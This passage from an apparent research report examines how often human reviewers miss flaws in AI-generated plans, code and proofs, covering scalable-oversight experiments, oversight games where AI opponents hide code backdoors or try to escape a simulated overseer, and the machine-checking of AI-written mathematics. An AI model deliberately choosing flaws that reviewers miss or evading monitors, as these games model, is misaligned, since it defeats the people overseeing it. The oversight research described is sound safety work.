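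The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* reports a similar pattern in data from a scanner game in which players look for 78 illegal items. Players found items that appeared more than 1% of the time in 92% of cases, but items that appeared less than 0.15% of the time in only 27%.

One explanation is a shift in the criterion, the amount of suspicion that a reviewer needs before rejecting something. Suppose that a reviewer misses 10% of the flaws and rejects 10% of the sound outputs. Then flaws become rare, and the miss rate rises to 40% although the reviewer is as good as ever at telling sound from flawed work. By the formula for d', the false alarm rate must have fallen to about 1%. Among 1,000 outputs, 10 of them flawed, the results would be:

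| | Flaws missed | Sound outputs rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Before the shift | 1 | 99 |
| After the shift | 4 | 10 |

The reviewer now makes 14 mistakes instead of 100. The shift is a bad idea only if one missed flaw does more harm than about 30 false alarms, which is easily true of a missed diabetic emergency but perhaps not of a typo.

Researchers disagree about why people miss rare targets. Fleck and Mitroff (2007), in *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search*, found that people often knew they had missed something but had answered too quickly, and could catch the mistake if allowed to correct their last response. They doubted that rarity generally causes high miss rates. But Wolfe and colleagues later tested seven remedies, and slowing people down did not help, according to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*. Only bursts of frequent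 targets with feedback reduced misses, and they also increased false alarms. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, tested 60 people with targets present in 10% or 50% of searches and attributed the misses mainly to wandering attention.

Planting flaws to keep reviewers alert may not help them find rarer kinds of flaw. In *Target-rate effect in continuous visual search*, people missed the rarer kind of target more often even when the total number of targets stayed the same. Reviewers who regularly find planted typing errors might therefore still miss rare logical ones. Rewards may help, since rewarding some targets more than others improved the detection of rare ones in *Graded prioritisation of targets in search*. But when reward and frequency favoured different targets, frequency had the stronger influence.

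How far all this applies to reading code or reports is uncertain. In the table, the doctors faced the rarest flaws and missed about two thirds of them. Kaufman and Murali's programmers, who faced equal numbers of sound and faulty assertions, missed about half of the faulty ones. That fits the prevalence effect, but the two groups also differed in nearly everything else.

### Confidence that did not follow accuracy

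Reviewers who were wrong usually felt about as sure as those who were right. Dissanayake and colleagues' participants were slightly less confident when they missed a defect than when they fixed one (averaging 3.94 and 4.22 in the second round), but the gap was too small to be useful.

This is partly to be expected. People who notice a problem usually fix it or reject the output, so those who approve a flawed output are mostly people who saw nothing wrong. They are confident because they found no problems, whether they searched thoroughly or looked in the wrong place.

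Confidence was more informative for Basili and Selby's code readers and for the judges in Carro and colleagues' debates. Both groups may have had better grounds for confidence than someone who had run one example, because the code readers had worked through every part of the program and the judges had read arguments for both answers.

### When people and AI did better together

High miss rates don't mean that people would be better off without AI. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and both together. It reports the results as Hedges' g, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, which is the typical spread of individual results.

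People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (g = −0.23). These are the results of that second comparison under different conditions:

| Condition | People with AI compared with the better of the two alone |
|---|---|
| People were better than the AI | +0.46 |
| The AI was better than people | −0.54 |
| The task was to choose between given options | −0.27 |
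| The task was to create something | +0.19, not significantly different from zero |

Two tasks from the same research group illustrate the first two rows. In both, the AI alone was right 73% of the time. People classified birds correctly 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI's help. People judged correctly whether hotel reviews were fake 55% of the time alone and 69% with help, so they would have done better to accept every answer from the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI.

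There is also a simple arithmetical reason. For a choice between two options, overruling a wrong answer makes it right and overruling a right answer makes it wrong. With prevalence $p$, miss rate $m$ and false alarm rate $f$, a reviewer improves on the AI only if

$$p\,(1-m) > (1-p)\,f$$

A reviewer who misses half of the errors and wrongly overrules 10% of the correct answers helps only if the AI is wrong more than one time in six. If the AI is wrong less often than that, the same reviewer makes the final answers less accurate on average. This is less of a problem in writing or programming, where rejecting sound work may only waste time.

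A later analysis, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, covers 1,955 results from 420 papers on generative AI, almost none of which were in the 2024 analysis. People again did better with AI than alone (g = 0.53), and people with AI again did worse than the better of the two (g = −0.35). The second figure comes from only 171 results, because few experiments tested the AI by itself. AI agents searched for the papers and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each step, so some of the data may be wrong. But the two analyses found similar results in different papers, so the 2024 result is unlikely to be a fluke. It may not hold in every period, since the 2024 analysis found no overall effect in either direction among the experiments from 2022 and 2023, as *Confirmation bias* notes.

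In the later analysis, people gained more from AI when the two divided the work, for example by taking different parts of the task. This differs from having a person check everything the AI does, and only three experiments in the 2024 analysis used a fixed division.

Feedback may matter too. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human-AI synergy*, re-examined the 74 papers behind the 2024 analysis and found that only 10 included conditions in which people learned the right answers as they went along. When the AI explained its answers and people got feedback, people and AI together tended to do better than either alone (g = 0.3, with an interval from −0.18 to 0.48). With explanations but no feedback, they did worse (g = −0.31). The first effect, estimated from 24 results, could be zero, and none of the experiments randomly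 varied whether people got feedback. Reviewers at work often get little feedback, since a flaw they miss may not be discovered for months.

### Weaknesses the experiments share

Many of the experiments gave people little time. Someone given three minutes to answer a question about 5,000 tokens of text probably misses more than a careful person with more time would. But the doctors and programmers in these experiments had no other patients or deadlines, and many real reviewers have even less time per item. The miss rates could therefore be higher or lower than in real work.

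Many participants were students or crowdworkers. Vaccaro and colleagues later found that crowdworkers gained less from AI than other people did, so results from crowdworkers may understate how useful AI help is to professionals. The doctors' results suggest that professional training alone doesn't lower the miss rate much.

Most of the AI models in these experiments are out of date. The planning agent in He and colleagues' experiment used GPT-3.5, and Wen and colleagues' models were small even at the time. Newer models make fewer mistakes, but those that remain may be harder to find. How well results from planted flaws still apply depends less on the model used than on whether today's models make the same kinds of mistakes.

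Flaws were also far more common in most experiments than they would be in everyday use of a good AI system. If the prevalence effect applies here, people miss a larger share of flaws in everyday use than the table shows.

Reviewers' mistakes harmed nobody in these experiments, and at least one of Dissanayake and colleagues' participants tried less hard for that reason. Real consequences might therefore lower the miss rates, but perhaps only for flaws that reviewers can recognise.

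Finally, an experiment in which people miss most of the flaws is more striking than one in which they catch nearly all of them, so researchers may be more likely to write it up and journals to publish it. Evidence from related research partly contradicts this. In their 2024 analysis, Vaccaro and colleagues found no sign of such a bias when they compared people working with AI to the better of people alone or AI alone. When they compared them to people alone, they found signs of the opposite bias, since experiments in which AI helped seemed more likely to be published. Those tests didn't look at miss rates, though. Researchers who study missed flaws also tend to choose flaws that they expect people to miss, such as Dissanayake and colleagues' defects, which had to pass the automatic checks. The lowest miss rate in the table comes from a paper on how to score summaries, in which the test with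 planted errors was secondary.

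## Whether the results carry over to plans by much stronger AI

In nearly all of these experiments, the researchers knew which outputs were flawed because they had planted the errors, run the program against a long list of tests, or asked a specialist who had more time than the reviewers. If an AI system plans better than any specialist, nobody can tell whether its plan is flawed before people act on it.

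Nobody can calculate a miss rate without knowing which flaws a plan contains. Planting flaws or comparing several reviewers' findings doesn't solve the problem, because a much stronger AI may make kinds of mistake that nobody thinks to plant or look for. Carrying out the plan eventually produces a result, but that result may take years to appear and be hard to interpret. If a city follows an AI's flood-protection plan and stays dry for ten years, the plan may have been good, or the rivers may never have risen far enough to test it.

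Predictions about much stronger planners therefore have to extrapolate from weaker ones, and people can reasonably extrapolate in opposite directions.

### Why reviewers may miss a larger share

People complain about the flaws they notice, and developers fix what people complain about, so most of the flaws left in a better AI's plans may be ones that people don't notice. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on a family of open language models, describes this pattern in mathematics, where language models rarely make surface mistakes, so a paper can read well and still contain a fundamental error that takes an expert a long time to find.

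Suppose that reviewers catch 90% of the flaws that are easy to see and 15% of those that are hard to see. A stronger AI makes almost none of the easy mistakes and half as many of the hard ones:

| | Weaker AI: flaws | Caught | Stronger AI: flaws | Caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to see | 60 | 54 | 3 | 2.7 |
| Hard to see | 40 | 6 | 20 | 3 |
| Total | 100 | 60 | 23 | 5.7 |

The miss rate rises from 40% to 75%, even though the reviewers are as good as before. The two catch rates would also fall if rare flaws made people less watchful or a reliable AI made them less willing to check, as in the visual-search and recruiting experiments.

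The argument assumes that the easy-to-spot flaws disappear first as AI gets stronger. If easy-to-spot and hard-to-spot flaws both fell by half, the miss rate would stay at 40%.

### Why fewer flaws may get through anyway

In the same example, the number of missed flaws falls from 40 to about 17. This number matters more than the miss rate to people affected by the approved plans.

A stronger AI might also explain its plans better, for instance by listing the assumptions that matter most. That will depend on what its developers reward. The hand-written explanations in Chen and colleagues' robot experiment helped people judge plans, while the training in Wen and colleagues' experiment made wrong answers more convincing.

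Better tools could help too, including AI critics, debates, and AI systems that check mathematical proofs. In *QED* (2026), one such checker examined 214 AI-written proofs and accepted 17, and specialists then agreed with all 17 acceptances. With only 17 cases, the share of wrong proofs among those it accepts could still be as high as about 16%. The specialists' agreement also doesn't show how many correct proofs the checker rejected.

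The strongest reason for optimism is that people can sometimes test a result without following the reasoning behind it. A Hadamard matrix is a square table of plus and minus ones in which any two rows agree in exactly half of the columns. Mathematicians had long looked for one with 668 rows, the smallest size for which nobody knew an example. Liu (2026), in *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research*, reports that three researchers working with Claude announced one in August 2026. However the matrix was found, a short program can check it by testing whether each of the 222,778 pairs of rows agrees in exactly 334 columns.

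Some plans can be partly checked without knowing how the AI arrived at them. For example, a program can confirm that a staff rota gives nobody two shifts at once, but not that the staff will put up with it.

### Two planners

An invented example shows how both arguments can be right. Planner A makes mistakes in 200 of 1,000 plans, and reviewers catch 60% of the flawed ones. Planner B is much stronger and makes mistakes in 20 of 1,000, but these are hard to see, and reviewers catch 10%. People trust B with bigger decisions, so each of its flawed plans does five times as much harm. Reviewers miss 80 flawed plans from A and 18 from B, but the 18 do slightly more harm in total.

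| | Planner A | Planner B |
|---|---|---|
| Flawed plans | 200 | 20 |
| Flawed plans approved | 80 | 18 |
| Cost of each | 1 | 5 |
| Harm without review | 200 | 100 |
| Harm with review | 80 | 90 |

The harm per plan is the product of prevalence $p$, miss rate $m$ and the cost $c$ of a flaw:

$$\text{harm per plan} = p \times m \times c$$

This gives 0.2 × 0.4 × 1 = 0.08 for A and 0.02 × 0.9 × 5 = 0.09 for B. B does slightly more harm than A, although it is wrong a tenth as often. Review prevents only a tenth of the harm from B's flaws.

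The comparison is sensitive to the numbers. B does less harm than A if each of its flaws is less than about 4.4 times as harmful as each of A's, or if reviewers catch more than 20% of B's flaws instead of 10%. If the flaws were equally harmful, B would do 18 units of harm and A would do 80.

False alarms make review of B look even worse. If reviewers also reject 10% of the sound plans, they reject 80 sound plans and 120 flawed ones from A, but 98 sound plans and only two flawed ones from B. Of the B plans they approve, 2% are flawed, the same share as before the review. Reviewers reject B's flawed and sound plans equally often, so their verdicts don't help distinguish the two.

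An organisation that used both planners might not notice the difference, because B's record would show fewer visible failures.

### Reviewers who know less than the AI

Researchers can imitate the problem while experts are still available. Cotra (2021), in *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models*, proposed working with models that already outperform particular people at particular tasks. Others call a common form of this design sandwiching, because the AI's ability lies between that of two groups of people:

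1. Researchers choose a task at which the AI does better than lay participants but worse than experts.
2. The lay participants try to get correct answers out of the AI, with whatever method the researchers want to test. The experts stay out of it.
3. The experts grade the results.

If a method gives people without expertise the right verdicts, it might also work when no experts exist. Several experiments already described are set up in much the same way. Wen and colleagues' reviewers, for example, had three minutes with a text, and the researchers already knew the correct answers to the questions about it.

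In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022), people answered questions against a clock with the help of an unreliable chatbot and stated how confident they were. The instructions suggested testing the chatbot by asking for quotations from the story a question was about and searching the text to see whether they were real, or by asking for the best arguments for and against each answer. The researchers had noticed that the chatbot rarely contradicted itself, so they advised people to reset it several times. *A Comparative Analysis on Ethical Benchmarking in Large Language Models* (2024) reports that participants found effective ways to get trustworthy information out of the untrustworthy model.

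Anyone who can read can check a quotation against a story, but a plan by a much stronger AI may contain nothing so easy to check. A commenter on Cotra's post considered people's inability to evaluate outcomes the main problem. In the commenter's example, someone who asks for a design for a fusion power plant may not understand their own needs well enough to ask the right questions, let alone judge the design. Sandwiching can test this problem only where experts know the right questions. It also treats the experts' verdicts as correct, but Huang and colleagues' specialists missed at least 28% of the planted errors in their own fields.

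### Questions that a web search does not settle

For a sandwich, researchers need tasks that lay people can't simply look up. Rein and colleagues built GPQA for this kind of use. It consists of 448 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, written by specialists, with four possible answers each. *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026) gives these results:

| | Correct answers |
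|---|---|
| Guessing | 25% |
| Highly skilled people from other fields, with web access | 34% |
| Specialists in the field | 65% |
| Specialists, not counting mistakes they recognised afterwards | 74% |

The people from other fields averaged more than half an hour per question and scored 34%, which is what someone would get by knowing the answers to 12% of the questions and guessing the rest. Searching the web for longer would probably not have helped them much, because they lacked the knowledge to judge what they found.

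GPQA measures how well people answer questions, not how well they review an AI's answers. Reviewers who see an answer with its reasoning might do better, because they can test the reasoning, or worse, because it sounds convincing. To find out, researchers could show people from other fields a mix of right and wrong AI answers to GPQA questions and record which they accept. The experiment would still depend on the answer key, and a quarter of the specialists' answers disagreed with it even after discounting mistakes the specialists themselves recognized, so the key becomes doubtful on the hard questions that matter most here.

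### Easy tasks were not safe either

In a 2024 article in *Nature*, Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues looked for a safe zone of easy tasks where language models make no mistakes or people notice them all. They compared the errors of several model families, and people's ability to spot those errors, across tasks of different difficulty.

Language models did better on tasks that people found easy, but the larger and more heavily trained models still made some mistakes on them, and people did not reliably notice these mistakes. Earlier models often avoided questions they could not answer, while later ones more often gave answers that looked sensible but were wrong. In AlphaGalileo's *Large artificial intelligence language models, increasingly unreliable* (2024), Schellaert concludes that supervision by users is not the solution, because people trust the models too much and don't recognise wrong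 results at different levels of difficulty.

These results are partial evidence against the idea that easy mistakes disappear first, since some remained. They support the idea that answers become more convincing while still containing errors. But the models tested date from 2024 or earlier, and current ones make far fewer mistakes on easy tasks. Zhou and colleagues' design is more useful today than their figures, because it shows how supervision errors change with task difficulty.

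### A model of the gap between overseer and AI

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to calculate how oversight changes as an AI becomes stronger than its overseer. They treated oversight as a game between an overseer and an opponent that tries to get past it, and used AI models in both roles. Overseeing such an opponent is harder than reviewing a planner that only makes honest mistakes, because a deliberate deceiver can choose the flaws its reviewers are least likely to see.

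The researchers gave each model two Elo scores, one for each role. Elo scores come from chess and turn a difference in strength into a chance of winning:

$$P(\text{overseer wins}) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(E_O - E_G)/400}}$$

Here $E_G$ is the overseer's score and $E_O$ is the opponent's. If the scores are equal, each side wins half the time. An overseer who trails by 400 points wins one game in eleven.

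Engels and colleagues then related these scores to general ability, which they measured by the models' ratings on Chatbot Arena. They assumed three phases. Below some level of general ability, a model can't play the game at all and extra ability makes no difference. Above that level, skill at the game rises in a straight line with general ability. Above a second level, skill stops rising because the model already plays as well as possible. In noughts and crosses, for example, two perfect players always draw. The pattern roughly fitted a simple counting game in which players take turns adding one to four to a total, and the first to reach 21 wins.

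They then fitted such lines to four oversight games and estimated how often oversight would succeed against an opponent 400 points stronger in general ability:

| Game | The overseer's task | Whose skill rose with general ability | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Five villagers identify a hidden enemy among them | Both, the overseer's faster | 13.5% |
| Debate | A judge picks the right side | The overseer's only | 51.7% |
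| Backdoor Code | Find a hidden malfunction in a program | Both, the opponent's faster | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop a simulated AI from escaping | Mostly the overseer's | 9.4% |

The debate figure is less impressive than it looks, because a judge could be right 50% of the time by flipping a coin. Success rates fell further as the opponents got stronger, though in debate they levelled off at about 50%.

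The code game provides the closest equivalent to a miss rate. Stronger models won it more often, but only because more of their hidden malfunctions worked. The overseer was no more likely to overlook a working malfunction when a stronger model had written it. This is some evidence against the view that stronger models write flaws that are harder to spot. But the malfunctions were small, and Engels and colleagues say that people would often have found them obvious.

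### Chains of overseers

The estimates in the table assume that weaker models can oversee stronger ones in several steps. A trusted model oversees one that is somewhat stronger, which then counts as trusted and oversees the next. Each step is easier than overseeing the strongest model directly because the gap is smaller, but every step has to succeed, so the overall chance of success is the product of the chances at each step.

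Their formula shows when this helps. Take a total gap of 400 points, and suppose that skill in both roles rises by one point for each point of general ability. The chance that the whole chain succeeds is then:

| | One step | Two steps | Three steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both roles equally easy | 9% | 6% | 3% |
| Overseer has a 400-point advantage at equal ability | 50% | 58% | 56% |

Splitting the gap into two steps makes oversight worse in the first row but better in the second, because there overseeing is the easier job. Intermediate AI overseers would therefore help people review plans only if spotting a flaw in a plan is easier than writing a plan whose flaws go unnoticed. Nobody has measured whether it is.

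The calculation also assumes that the steps are independent, that the straight lines continue beyond the models the researchers tested, and that a model that has passed its check is a trustworthy overseer from then on. These assumptions might not hold for a real planner. Chatbot Arena ratings reflect what users like as well as ability. The models played their roles because the researchers prompted them to, and no human overseer took part.

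The games also don't cover cases where nobody knows the answer, since someone could always tell who had won. The most useful result for plans is probably that the four curves differ so much. The same gap in ability can leave an overseer with some advantage in one task and almost none in another, so a curve measured on code is of little use for predicting how well people would oversee plans for a hospital or a power grid.

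### Mathematics in 2026

Mathematicians already face AI output that arrives faster than they can check it. OpenAI gave an unreleased model about 4,000 problems and, on 6 October 2026, published 722 manuscripts that the model wrote. *What the Machine Invented* (Xie, 2026) describes 372 families of related results, including claimed solutions to many prominent open problems.

Three of the AI-written math manuscripts OpenAI released were removed within a day, after someone found a sign error in a proof, and OpenAI revised another fourteen. *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (Techno-Science, 2026) reports that about 42% of the main results had a machine-checked version then. For the rest, readers had to rely on the written argument. In *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (Information Age, 2026), an expert who tried to read one of the papers said a journal editor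 would have thrown it straight in the bin. *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* (International Business Times) reports that an independent advisory group OpenAI had consulted did not endorse the findings. Review of major results can take months or years.

Seventeen of the 722 papers, about 2%, were withdrawn or revised, but this is not the share of flawed papers because it counts only errors found in the first few days. Liu reports that OSVerify, an AI checker, found mistakes that OpenAI's own model had overlooked in each of 11 OpenAI preprints. Those 11 papers don't give an error rate for the whole release either, because Liu helped develop the group of tools that includes OSVerify and chose the examples to show what the tools can do.

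The load is growing outside OpenAI too. The preprint site arXiv received 284,486 new papers in all subjects in 2025, 53% more than in 2022, and *K2-Horizon* puts the increase for the first nine months of 2026 at another 30%.

First Proof, a project run by research mathematicians, tests AI systems on problems whose solutions nobody has published. In its first round, in February 2026, systems such as GPT-5.2 Pro confidently produced proofs for all ten problems. Two survived expert review, according to The Sociable's *OpenAI submitted models to the hardest math test yet for AI*. OpenAI's own entry did better. After consulting experts, the company said at least six of its ten solutions were probably right, but mathematicians soon found possible holes in one of the six.

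The second round, described in *First Proof Second Batch* (2026), had formal grading. Four systems produced 39 proofs, and two or three mathematicians refereed each one. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) later used these verdicts to test AI checkers. It dropped the weakest system and kept only proofs that every referee rated essentially flawless or every referee sent back for major revisions. That left 16 of about 30 proofs, 13 flawed and 3 correct. So for nearly half of the proofs, the referees had not unanimously given either verdict, even though the problems came from mathematicians who already had the solutions.

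A third round in October took the reader's time into account. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) reports that an incorrect solution could score below zero, while a blank page or an admitted partial result scored zero. This rule rewards a system for holding back a proof that would only waste a referee's time. Most of the experiments with human reviewers did not score how much work the AI's wrong outputs caused.

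### A proof that nobody has to read

Lean is a programming language for writing mathematical statements and proofs that a computer can check. A small program at its core accepts a proof only if each step follows from the previous ones and the accepted rules, so a reviewer can approve a theorem without understanding why it is true.

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. The proof, which he had worked on with Claude, was about 17 million lines of Lean. One person would need more than 50 working years to read it at 150 lines an hour, the rate Fagan recommended for operating-system code. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that Alpöge said he was presenting the proof before he had mastered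 much of the mathematics around it.

Yet it took other people only a day to confirm it. Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) gives four conditions and explains how the proof met each one:

1. The formal statement of the hypothesis is correct. It was already part of Mathlib, a shared library of Lean mathematics, and experts had examined it there.
2. The code compiles. Dozens of people reported that it did.
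3. The code proves that statement and not a similar one. Two independent tools compared them.
4. The proof is valid. Several checkers, written in different programming languages, accepted it.

This is the strongest case for the optimistic argument, because reviewers could be confident in the result even though the AI's reasoning went far beyond what any of them could follow. Software settled the last three conditions, but the first requires people to agree on what the formal statement should say.

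People often get such statements wrong. For *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026), researchers translated the main theorems of 50 papers into Lean by hand and reviewed the translations. Repeated AI audits then found mistakes in 11 of the 50. They also showed that seven other papers had left out an assumption, usually a trivial one, without which the theorem was false. FormalConjectures, a larger collection with 3,604 formal statements, had merged 511 corrections of this kind by early October.

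### When the check covers something else

Unlike the Riemann hypothesis, Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe three of the four fundamental forces, did not have a statement ready before OpenAI's proof. In October, OpenAI announced that its model had proved that the theory exists in a strict mathematical sense, and asked five physicists to assess the claim. The committee said that it did not claim to fully understand the 1,147-page written proof. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* describes how the committee relied on the Lean version, which is about a million lines long.

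Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) write in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* that the hard question is whether the formal proof establishes the theorem that was announced, rather than whether the proof is valid. The formal theorem that OpenAI offered as a test was slightly too weak to show that the result was Yang–Mills theory, so the committee wrote stronger tests, which the submission passed.

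The blog post *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt* points out that the official description of the prize problem excludes this weak form of existence unless the proof also establishes further properties of the theory. The critic and the committee agree on the code itself but disagree about whether it answers the question, which no proof checker can settle.

The proof that software checks can also differ from the one people read. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) gives a simple example. A user wanted to show that $x^3 - x^2 - x + 1$ is never negative when $x$ is at least −1, and argued that it equals $(x-1)(x+1)^2$. This is wrong, because at $x = 0$ the first expression is 1 and the second is −1. The correct form is $(x-1)^2(x+1)$. When the user asked ChatGPT to write the argument in Lean, it returned a proof that used the correct form, and Lean accepted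 it. Anyone who took this as approval of the user's argument would have missed the error.

They found the same kind of gap in OpenAI's September proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. One estimate in the paper is stronger than the matching one in the code, and another has a different proof. They don't claim the paper is wrong. Hansen thinks the code does contain a solution, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026), and OpenAI says its models may have produced two different proofs. But a later reader who relies on an estimate from the paper is relying on something no computer has checked.

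### Why most plans have no such checker

Vishnu Jejjala, a physicist at the University of the Witwatersrand, says in Head Topics' *Leading Physicists Reject OpenAI's Yang-Mills Claim* that Yang–Mills suited a machine because the target was fixed, somebody had written down the criteria, and a computer could verify the answer line by line. He contrasts this with finding a theory of quantum gravity, where physicists first have to choose the right principles.

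Most plans are more like the second problem. For example, a hospital might ask an AI to plan its move to a new records system "without putting patients at risk". A program can check that the budget adds up, that every ward has trained staff on the day, and that no step depends on a later one. It can't check that the plan avoids putting patients at risk, because nobody has a formal definition of that risk that covers everything the hospital cares about.

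Plans are also hard to verify by proof because they start from claims about the world, such as how long the night staff need to learn the system, rather than from axioms that everyone accepts. If an AI proved the plan safe in a formal model of the hospital, the proof would apply to the real hospital only as far as the model was accurate. If the model left out the fact that two wards share a printer for medicine labels, the plan would pass the check and the labels might still be late. Reviewers would no longer have to inspect the plan's reasoning, but they would have to inspect the descriptions of the goal and the hospital. Experience with formal statements in mathematics suggests that people make mistakes in such descriptions too.

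The hospital can still try out parts of the plan. It could move one ward first, keep the old system running, and expand only if nothing goes wrong. People can judge the result of a trial without following the AI's reasoning, as with the check of the Hadamard matrix, but the trial covers only what happens in that ward while it runs. It is no use for a plan that people can carry out only once, or whose harm appears much later.

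### Measurements that would improve the prediction

The most direct experiment would measure how the miss rate changes with the capability gap while keeping the share of flawed plans fixed. Researchers would give AI models of increasing strength the same planning tasks and have specialists with plenty of time find the naturally occurring flaws. They would then show each reviewer a mixture in which, say, 20% of each model's plans are flawed. Without the fixed share, fewer of the stronger models' plans would be flawed, and researchers couldn't tell whether reviewers missed a larger share of flaws because the flaws were harder to see or because they were rarer.

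Such an experiment is feasible. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the miss rate from 40% to 60%, researchers would need about 95 flawed plans from each model, assuming independent verdicts. That means roughly 475 plans per model if 20% are flawed and about 4,750 if 2% are, which is one reason experiments rarely use realistic shares. A smaller second experiment could vary the share of flawed plans for a single model to measure that effect separately. Researchers also need to include sound plans, so they can use the false alarm rate to tell whether reviewers lost the ability to distinguish flawed plans from sound ones or just became more trusting.

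Researchers could also test this relationship by having students, practitioners and specialists review the same plans, instead of changing the AI. If the miss rate depends only on the gap between reviewer and AI, a specialist reviewing a strong model's plans should miss about the same share of flaws as a student reviewing a correspondingly weaker model's plans. If it depends mainly on whether the reviewer knows about the particular flaw, as in Braz and colleagues' experiment on security, the size of the gap won't predict much.

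Researchers should also record how much harm each missed flaw would have caused. In the two-planner example, the ranking depends on whether B's flaws do more or less than 4.4 times as much harm as A's, and none of the experiments on missed flaws measured such a ratio.

Finally, mathematics offers a way to measure how often reviewers miss flaws in work that nobody can yet fully verify. More than half of the main results in OpenAI's October release had no machine-checked proof when it appeared. If mathematicians wrote down now which of these papers they would accept, and how sure they were, later formal checks and corrections would show how often they were wrong. Someone would also have to compare each formal proof with the paper's own argument, because a theorem can be formally proved even if that argument fails. The results would apply first to proofs, and only with caution to plans.
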